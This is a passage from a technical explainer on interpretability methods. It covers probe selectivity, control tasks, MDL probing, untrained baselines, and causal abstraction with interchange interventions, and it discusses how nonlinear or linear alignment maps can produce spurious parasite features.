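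A probe can have low selectivity even when the information is present. The linear probe found the tags with much higher selectivity than the large MLP did, using the same hidden states. Choosing between probes is harder when the stronger one is clearly more accurate. Hewitt and Liang compared MLPs with a bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, on predicting which word each word depends on grammatically. After tuning for selectivity, their best MLP was 92.8% accurate with a selectivity of 3.0, and the bilinear probe was 91.0% accurate with a selectivity of 7.9. They took the MLP's higher accuracy as a sign that some information about sentence structure is not available to a bilinear function. But the MLP's selectivity is low enough that memorising could account for its 1.8-point lead.

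Selectivity also depends on the model being probed. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) repeated the part-of-speech test on GPT-2 and on an untrained copy with random weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe's ability to learn random tags, it would be the same on both models, but it was much lower on the untrained copy.

| Probe | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
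|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy measures how well a probe can memorise labels from particular hidden states, which depends partly on how easily it can recognise the word. Any probe will therefore look less selective on a network that represents word identity clearly.

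The prompting method in the last row learns vectors to place before the input, and GPT-2 itself outputs the tag, without a separate classifier. It learned the least of the three methods on the untrained copy, as a good probe should, but had the lowest selectivity on the trained model. It therefore ranks best by the first baseline and worst by the second. The rankings may differ because the added vectors change what GPT-2 computes, so the method can use the trained network's own abilities to memorise the random tags.

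### Untrained networks

The copy with random weights is a separate baseline. If a probe does equally well on the trained and untrained networks, it can predict the target from input information that a random network preserves, so its score is not evidence that training added anything. Equal scores also do not show that the trained network lacks the property or does not use it.

Hewitt and Liang trained an MLP probe to predict parts of speech from ELMo's trained second layer and from untrained recurrent layers on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. The probe's accuracy was 97.0% on the trained layer and 97.1% on the untrained ones, so accuracy alone gave no sign that the trained layer had learned anything about grammar. Its selectivity was 8.8 on the trained layer and 1.6 on the untrained ones, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising words when it used the trained layer.

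The result depends heavily on which weights are random. Trained embeddings already contain a lot of information about a word's usual part of speech, so random layers above them make a strong baseline. In the GPT-2 experiment all the weights were random, and the MLP probe's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 47.9%. The two experiments also differ in data and probe training time, but a researcher who reports only "a random network" omits the most important detail, which is which weights were random.

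### How hard the probe had to work

Accuracy ignores how much data or how large a probe it took to reach a score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as the length of a message. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of t₁ labels without any model, which takes log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

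L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | hᵢ₊₁),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and yᵢ₊₁ and hᵢ₊₁ are the labels and hidden states of the next one. A probe that finds the rule early makes the later blocks cheap to send.

For ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode and the random tags 515. Without any model, either set would take about 5,100. At the embedding layer, an MLP predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but their code was longer in all ten.

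Voita and Titov also tried a code that counts the probe's weights directly in the description length and removes units that don't shorten the total. From two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Training thus finds a suitable probe size, so a researcher doesn't have to pick one by hand.

Pimentel and colleagues, in *Pareto Probing* (2020), avoid choosing a single probe. They compare accuracy and complexity across a whole family of probes and keep those that no other probe beats on both. If A(c) is the best accuracy of any probe with complexity at most c, one can summarise the resulting curve by the area under it,

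∫₀ᶜᵐᵃˣ A(c) dc,

which they call the Pareto hypervolume. The upper limit, cmax, is necessary because the area would otherwise be infinite. For a nonlinear format, the limit matters a great deal. The accuracy on the XOR of two bits stays at 75% or less until the probe has two hidden units and then jumps to 100%. A limit just above the jump makes the XOR look poorly represented, while a high limit makes it look almost as accessible as the bits themselves.

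Both measures also depend on which family of probes the researcher uses. A list stored by magnitude would take many bits to send with an ordinary MLP probe, which can hardly read it, but far fewer with an onion probe. A long code can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong family.

### A control that overturned a result

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used random labels to check MLP probes on current language models. It tested 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 72 cases. Nadaf could read the answer in 61 of them with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state. A case counted as readable if the answer was among the lens's top ten predictions more than 10% of the time. A version of the lens with a small correction for each layer added one case.

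Nadaf then trained MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units and tested them on words outside their training data. Each probe had to beat a control probe trained on shuffled answers by at least 5 points. By this standard, the MLP probe was the only decoder that worked in 5 of the 72 cases, and no decoder worked in another 5. However, the corrected lens had also worked, just above the threshold, in one of the five cases Nadaf lists as MLP successes. The clearest success was naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, where top-ten accuracy was 91% for the MLP, 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens.

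On the task of naming an object's colour, the MLP probes scored 0.82 to 0.88 across the six models, but their controls scored 0.88 to 0.99. There are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most of them, whatever the object. Nadaf therefore discarded the result for all six models.

This control has a narrower use than Hewitt and Liang's. They wanted the same words to appear in training and testing, so that a memorised tag would count. If the control probe is tested only on new words, as the real one is, memorised answers don't help and it can exploit only the frequency of each label. Its 35% on first letters fits this explanation, since ten guesses cover 38% of the alphabet. The control detects lucky guessing, and testing on new words keeps memorised answers from raising the score.

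The five successes don't establish Nadaf's interpretation that the models encode the information nonlinearly, because Nadaf compares the MLP only with the two lenses. Both lenses are tied to the model's output layer, whereas an ordinary linear probe can learn any direction. Without such a probe in the comparison, these cases are not evidence that a linear readout fails.

### Memorising and computing

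The object-colour case shows where random labels work well, but they are much worse at detecting a probe that computes the target from its parts. Suppose the copying network from the two-bit example stores its bits, a and b, for each word. An MLP probe with two hidden units will get a XOR b right every time. Given random labels for tens of thousands of words, it will get many wrong because it has too few weights to memorise them all. Its selectivity is therefore high, even though the probe computed the XOR itself. Random labels follow no rule, so a probe can achieve high selectivity by learning a simple rule such as XOR.

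The other safeguards don't close this gap:

- A limit of ten hidden units leaves plenty of room for an XOR, which needs two.
- The message for the XOR is short, because a small probe can learn it from few examples.
- An untrained network doesn't help if training created the two bits. The probe then fails on random weights and succeeds on trained ones, so the improvement looks like evidence for the XOR when it is only evidence for a and b.

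This is roughly what happened with Othello, where the MLP probe did far better on trained weights than on random ones but apparently computed the final XOR itself. A control with random labels would probably have missed this too.

Control tasks would reveal that the probe did the work if the network had only four possible hidden states, as in the bare two-bit example. There are 16 ways to label four states, and an MLP with two hidden units can learn all of them, so its control accuracy would be 100% and its selectivity zero. But its selectivity would also be zero on the masking network, which does store its variable as the XOR of two bits.

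Hewitt and Liang may have found a probe that was combining stored features. In "Environmental Systems Co.", "Systems" should be tagged as a singular proper noun because it is part of one company's name. Their MLP probe often tagged such words as *plural* proper nouns, and their linear probe did so much less. They suspect that the MLP found separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun, and combined them. They didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to examine a probe's errors as well as its score.

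### XORs that linear probes can read

A linear probe can't form an XOR from two separate bits, but the network might form one that it doesn't need. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Samuel Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities. Half of the statements contained the word "not". Linear probes on the language model LLaMA-2-13B could detect almost perfectly whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. This fact has no obvious use for a language model.

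Marks then shuffled the model's weights. Linear probes could still read each of the two simple features, but their accuracy on the XOR no longer exceeded 75%, which is what the rule "at least one is true" would score. So training had made the XOR readable, and a researcher who only compared a linear probe with an untrained baseline would have concluded that the network uses the XOR, though it may never do so.

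The finding does not always hold. In the discussion of the post, one reader tried a different model with product reviews and got over 90% on the simple features but at most 75% on the XOR. Another reported that XOR accuracy for Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. Even 75% might reflect some trace of the XOR, though, since logistic regression on two balanced bits alone would score close to 50%.

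A third reader suggested that such XORs come from interference. Suppose a network writes feature a slightly differently when b is also present, perhaps because both use the same attention heads. The hidden state is then

h = a·u + b·w + ab·d,

where u and w are the main directions and d is a small extra vector that appears only when both features are present. For two bits, a XOR b = a + b − 2ab. If d is not a combination of u and w, a linear probe can read all three terms and add them up. Noise may hide a small d, but the network needs no purpose for the XOR to become readable.

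Newgas (2025) worked out a related mechanism in *Compressed Computation*. He trained a single layer of 1,000 neurons so that a linear readout could recover the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, one positive and one negative. For any two inputs a and b, the neurons therefore form four groups, according to the signs of their weights on a and b. The table uses Newgas's typical values and ignores the other inputs. The last column gives an XOR readout calculated from the same values.

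| a | b | P: both weights positive | F: only a's positive | S: only b's positive | N: both negative | AND = 4(P + N − F − S) | XOR = (F + S − 2N) / 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The training rewarded only ANDs, but the neurons that provide them also provide the XOR. Newgas notes that other weights on the same groups of neurons give any truth table for two inputs. The other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons, but this works less well as more inputs are active. A language model that learned to compute some useful combinations of its features could therefore also make many useless ones linearly readable.

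### Holding out combinations

Keeping some combinations of values out of the probe's training data can partly distinguish a probe that memorises answers from a network that computes them. Suppose a network stores two digits and the target is their sum. A researcher can train the probe on 80 of the 100 possible pairs and test it on the other 20. The probe can read the sum for new pairs if the network stores it as a separate variable, but it will fail on them if it has only built a table of pairs and their sums. A probe that has learned to add will also pass, so success doesn't prove that the network did the addition.

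Two bits have only four combinations. If the probe trains on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) and is tested on (1, 1), the training labels for XOR are the same as those for OR. A linear probe that sees only a and b will learn OR and give the wrong answer on (1, 1), so this test keeps us from attributing the probe's own combination of a and b to the network.

The probe can also fail when the network does have a direction for the XOR. Suppose the hidden state has three perpendicular coordinates: a, b, and s times a XOR b. All three help predict the training labels, so the probe will use all three. With no penalty on its weights, logistic regression approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which classifies (1, 1) correctly only if s is greater than √1.5, or about 1.22. If the network represents the XOR only as strongly as each bit (s = 1), the probe gets the held-out case wrong.

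The masking network also fails the test, because no split of its four hidden states into training and test data can distinguish it from the copying network.

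## Checking by intervention, and why an unrestricted map defeats it

The masking network and the copying network differ only in their later layers, so a test must involve those layers to tell them apart. An intervention involves them because it changes the hidden state and then runs the rest of the network from there. If only the probe computes a variable, the network should contain nothing for the change to act on. Many researchers therefore hoped interventions would answer the question that probes leave open.

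The Othello edits worked through both a nonlinear probe and a linear one, so they confirmed that the network used the board state but didn't show in what format the network stored it. Causal abstraction is a framework for a stricter test. A researcher proposes an algorithm that could solve the network's task, matches each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the hidden state, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. If it always does, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

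### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Take a task with four bits, where the answer is "yes" if the two pairs of bits are both equal or both unequal. Let p be 1 if the first two bits differ and 0 if they agree, and let q be the same for the last two. One algorithm for the task computes p and q separately and answers "yes" when they match. Suppose a network has the hidden state

h = (h₁, h₂) = (p − q, p + q),

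and its later layers answer "yes" when h₁ is 0. Neither entry of h contains p or q alone.

An alignment map is an invertible function φ that re-expresses the hidden state in coordinates where each variable has its own place. Here the map is

φ(h) = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₂ − h₁)/2) = (p, q).

An interchange intervention uses such a map to transfer the value of one variable from a *source* input to a *base* input. It applies φ to both hidden states, replaces the base's coordinate for that variable with the source's, applies the inverse φ⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network on the result. The table shows a transfer of p.

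| | Bits | (p, q) | h | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | No |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | No |
| Base with the source's p | | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | Yes |

The algorithm also outputs "yes" when p and q are both 1, so the swap succeeds, even though neither input gives a "yes" by itself.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. The map above scores 100%. Without a map, swapping h₁ always gives the source's answer, and swapping h₂ never changes the base's answer. On random bits, either output matches the algorithm's prediction only half the time.

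Researchers usually have to train the map and then measure its accuracy on new pairs of inputs. Csordás and colleagues, for example, trained the rotation for their subspace edits. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out that most studies allow only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

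For nonlinear maps, they used reversible networks, which are easy to undo. Each layer splits the state into two halves, u and v, and computes

u′ = u + F(v), then v′ = v + G(u′),

where F and G are small neural networks. To go back, one computes v = v′ − G(u′) and then u = u′ − F(v). F and G don't need to be invertible themselves, because the way back only recomputes and subtracts them. Stacking more layers gives a more complex map.

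### A copying network that seems to compute an XOR

The copying network holds two bits, a and b, and copies both to its output. It doesn't compute an XOR, but a nonlinear map can make even this network pass the intervention check for an algorithm that does. The algorithm keeps a, computes x = a XOR b, then outputs a and a XOR x. Its outputs are correct because a XOR (a XOR b) is b.

The alignment map φ(a, b) = (a, a XOR b) is its own inverse. Under this map, transferring x from a source changes the base's hidden state to (a, a XOR x), where x is the source's value. The network copies these two bits to its output, and they match the algorithm's output under the same intervention. The interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, even though the only XORs in the procedure are in φ and φ⁻¹.

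No linear map could do this. Suppose the base is (0, 0). The sources (0, 1) and (1, 0) both have x = 1, so a swap with either has to raise b by 1. The source (1, 1) has x = 0, so a swap with it has to leave b unchanged. But (1, 1) is the sum of the other two sources, and under a linear map their effects would add up, so a swap with it would raise b by 2.

### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that something similar is possible in general. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, there is an alignment map with which every interchange intervention succeeds. The theorem has five assumptions:

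- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

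The second assumption is close to the injectivity that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for language models. The third can fail if the network's last layer is too narrow to make every word the top prediction, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The proof builds φ one layer at a time, starting with the hidden states that inputs actually produce. There are only countably many of these, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so φ can give each state a different value in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole state, and a lookup table can convert that coordinate's value into the value of whichever variable the researcher assigned to it.

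A swap mixes coordinates from different inputs into a combination that no input produces. The algorithm assigns this combination an output. By the third assumption, some hidden state makes the network give that output, and since there is no tie, uncountably many nearby states do too. The proof defines φ⁻¹ to send the combination to one of these states that is not already taken, so the network continues from there and gives the algorithm's output.

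φ⁻¹ therefore already contains the correct response to every possible swap. An unlimited probe has the same defect, since it can compute the target itself.

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, while those who allow any map can confirm any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, and note that the same debate about probes was never resolved.

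### Maps that succeed on random networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training would find it. To test whether training does, Sutter and colleagues used the equality task from the example above, with lists of four numbers in place of single bits. Their network, a three-layer MLP with 16 units per layer, was over 99% accurate.

The algorithm that computes both equalities fitted the first two layers much better than the third when the maps were linear, but it fitted all three almost perfectly when the map was a reversible network with ten layers. The apparent finding that the two equalities are no longer available as separate variables by the third layer therefore depended on using linear maps.

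On the same MLP with random weights, the most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy at the first layer. The theorem does not cover this case, because a random network does not solve the task. Swaps can succeed even though the network gets the unedited inputs wrong. When nothing is swapped, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel, and the network gives its own answer. After a swap they no longer cancel, so a trained map can steer the network to the right answer.

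The second task was indirect object identification, a common test for language models. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and later breaks off at "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm records in a single variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the 160M and 410M models learn the task.

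With nonlinear maps, the alignment was perfect for *randomly initialised* models of every size. The fully trained 31M and 70M models did slightly worse than their random versions, perhaps because the hidden states of such small models concentrate in a few directions late in training.

### Where the maps fail

The maps failed in some of the same experiments. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first list of numbers into a variable and works out the rest in one step. The theorem applies to this algorithm too, but accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a reversible network on 1,280,000 examples, its training accuracy did not exceed 55%. With only 1,000 examples, its training accuracy was over 99%, so it could memorise a small set but could not represent the map that the theorem guarantees.

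The MLP's hidden states help explain this. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same hidden state, but the network moves inputs with the same two equalities very close together. At the third layer, the closest pair with the same equalities was about 45 times closer than the closest pair with different equalities. Among the raw inputs, it was only about twice as close. Recovering the exact first list from such tightly grouped states takes a very precise map.

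On indirect object identification, the map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training data. It had apparently learned to recognise particular names rather than to compare any two names.

The complexity that a map needs also depends on training. The 410M Pythia model starts to learn the task at about step 3,000. Maps with eight reversible layers were nearly perfect throughout training, and even before it began. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance on the task, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues write that this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis in this case, but that they can't give a formal reason why it should.

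### Parasite features: linear maps can fail too

Going back to linear maps would have prevented the error in the copying network. But Sutter and colleagues noticed that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that linear maps can also learn part of the task. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one way a linear map can mislead.

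In English, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the subject's number, not its gender. Suppose a language model makes this choice correctly, and we add a neuron g that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behavior. Later layers select the verb using n, the state's position along a particular direction. The model outputs "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. For simplicity, suppose every subject is singular and has n = −1.

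The linear map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g) makes gender appear to control the verb, because its inverse adds the first coordinate back to the second. The table shows swaps of the first coordinate.

| Base | Source | n before | n after | Verb after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | −1 | 1 | are |
| Woman | Man | −1 | −3 | is |
| Man | Another man | −1 | −1 | is |

Transferring "feminine" into a sentence about a man changes "is" to "are", even though nothing in the model uses the gender neuron. The map detects gender along a direction that only separates the inputs, then adds the difference along another that only steers the output. Sutter and colleagues call this combination a parasite feature.

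A rotation is more limited because it must write along the same direction it reads. If the gender neuron takes the values −s and s, a rotation can raise n by at most s, half the difference between the genders. The swap then produces "are" only if s is greater than 1. Other linear maps can amplify the difference as much as necessary.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear parasite exists under fairly general conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, and another must steer the output. The map multiplies differences along the first direction by a factor and adds the result along the second. The factor must be large enough to carry any state across the output threshold when base and source belong to different groups, but small enough that differences within a group never do so. Such a factor exists if the groups are compact and far apart. A second theorem gives stricter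 conditions under which a rotation is enough.

### Gender and carrying in real models

To look for parasites in trained models, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole hidden state, then applies an invertible linear map to just two of the new coordinates. They then swap one of these two coordinates.

In Pythia-1B, such maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number, with strong effects across layers. Rotations had a weaker effect. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 8, and the best of the more flexible maps by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did as well as the other maps, multiplying the odds by about 12 to 13. (The published scores are the logarithms of these factors.) So restricting the map to rotations does not reliably prevent the problem either.

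The addition experiment is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible, unlike the idea that gender controls verb number. To add two-digit numbers, a model might add the ones digits, record whether to carry a 1, and add the carry to the sum of the tens digits. A published interpretability benchmark had proposed this algorithm for Llama 3.1 8B, which is over 99% accurate on such sums, but searching with rotations failed to find the carry variable.

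The more flexible maps seemed to find it. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so transferring "no carry" from the second sum to the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81. At layer 20, such swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time.

Three further tests suggest that this feature is a parasite:

- The maps could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, again with at least 96.6% success. Carrying in decimal addition has nothing to do with adding 3 or 7, so the success with 10 is no evidence that the model uses a carry variable.
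- In the two coordinates that the map found, sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, while moving along the *other* diagonal changed the answer. For real subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.
- Removing both coordinates from the hidden state lowered the accuracy of addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at 99.1%.

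The last test is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. Llama might also have a carry variable in another format, perhaps a nonlinear one. The tests are evidence against the direction that the maps found, but they do not settle whether Llama uses the algorithm.

Researchers also disagree about what makes such a feature spurious. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors described a similar illusion, in which one direction separates the inputs without affecting the output and a second, normally inactive direction changes the output. Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors replied that a faithful representation may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues count the illusion as a special case of a parasite, which is spurious because its two directions are causally unrelated in the model, though both can be in normal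 use. They admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define and give only conditions that they think are sufficient, such as two concepts being unrelated in the training data. Gender and verb number meet this condition, but carrying and the tens digit do not, so we have to use the three tests to judge the addition example.

### Does a map have to generalise?

One reply to the theorem is that its map is an extreme case of overfitting, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper. If a map must work on inputs unlike its training data, a lookup table will fail, as the map for indirect object identification did on new names.

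How much this requirement helps depends on how different the new inputs are. In the equality task, maps on a random network reached over 80% even on new inputs. The new numbers came from the same distribution as the old ones, so a map that had learned to compare numbers could handle both. Control tasks have the same weakness when a probe learns a rule.

Parasites can also pass a stricter test that uses words not seen in training. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that praise or criticise a meal or a form of entertainment, followed by a request for the sentiment. They trained a map to make the *topic* control the answer. On test sentences with entirely new nouns and adjectives, transferring the topic still made the intended sentiment about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The map generalised because, for all such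 words, the model separates food from entertainment and can steer sentiment. Only the link between topic and sentiment was spurious, and testing on new words does not check that link.

Researchers can also try to align the network with an algorithm that nobody believes it uses, such as one in which carrying adds 3. If the same kind of map succeeds, its success with the favoured algorithm is weak evidence that the network uses that algorithm. Testing on a random network is a different control, which can detect maps that solve the task by themselves. But it would probably miss a parasite, because a random network is unlikely to have a direction that steers verb number. The parasite would therefore fail there and succeed in the trained model, just as a real feature would.

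Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. According to Geiger and colleagues, early answers required only a mapping from physical states to computational states that preserves the steps, and "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this requirement was too easy to meet. Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as a better account, but they show that it doesn't settle which mappings to allow.

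The example is again the equality task, with a hypothetical system that computes whether the first pair is equal and, separately, the final answer, but never whether the second pair is equal. The second pair is equal exactly when the first-pair result matches the final answer. An invertible relabelling can therefore replace the intermediate variable that holds the final answer with one that holds whether the second pair is equal. The relabelled system computes both equalities and compares them, and every intervention on it has a counterpart in the original system.

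Geiger and colleagues argue that such questions are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. For parasites, prediction seems more useful. If Llama needed the carry variable that the map found, removing it should have disrupted addition, but it hardly did. The swaps could not have revealed this, because the map had been trained to make them succeed.

### A map whose form is fixed in advance

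Researchers can also restrict the map with a specific hypothesis about the format, as Csordás and colleagues did with the onion edit. At 64 channels, the edit has 1,920 values for the token vectors and 256 for the scales, so the restriction comes from its form rather than from a lack of parameters. To change the third token from b to a, it always adds the same vector, whatever the rest of the list contains. In lists of nine tokens, that vector has to work for all 30⁸ (about 656 billion) combinations of the other eight tokens.

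A deep reversible network has no such limit. It computes the change from the entire hidden state, so it can add a different vector for every list. The maps in the theorem's proof depend on this freedom, and so does the XOR map for the copying network, where the change to b depends on a. The onion edit's form excludes both kinds of map and also made the hypothesis easier to refute. The edit's success fell by more than half on networks of the same size trained without feedback.

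Restricting the edit's form doesn't prove that the onion code is the only one that fits. In the LSTM that Momeni and colleagues studied, an edit with a different fixed form did better. Csordás and colleagues also fixed the form of their edit after looking at the networks, though before training it.

It also doesn't prove that the learned vectors are the ones the network uses. The onion edit reads nothing from a source state, so it can't join an unrelated reading direction to a steering direction as a parasite does. But its trained vectors could still steer the network along a path it doesn't normally take. One could check this by comparing the edited hidden state with the state the network produces when it reads the target list. If the two are close, the edit reproduces the network's own format as well as its output.
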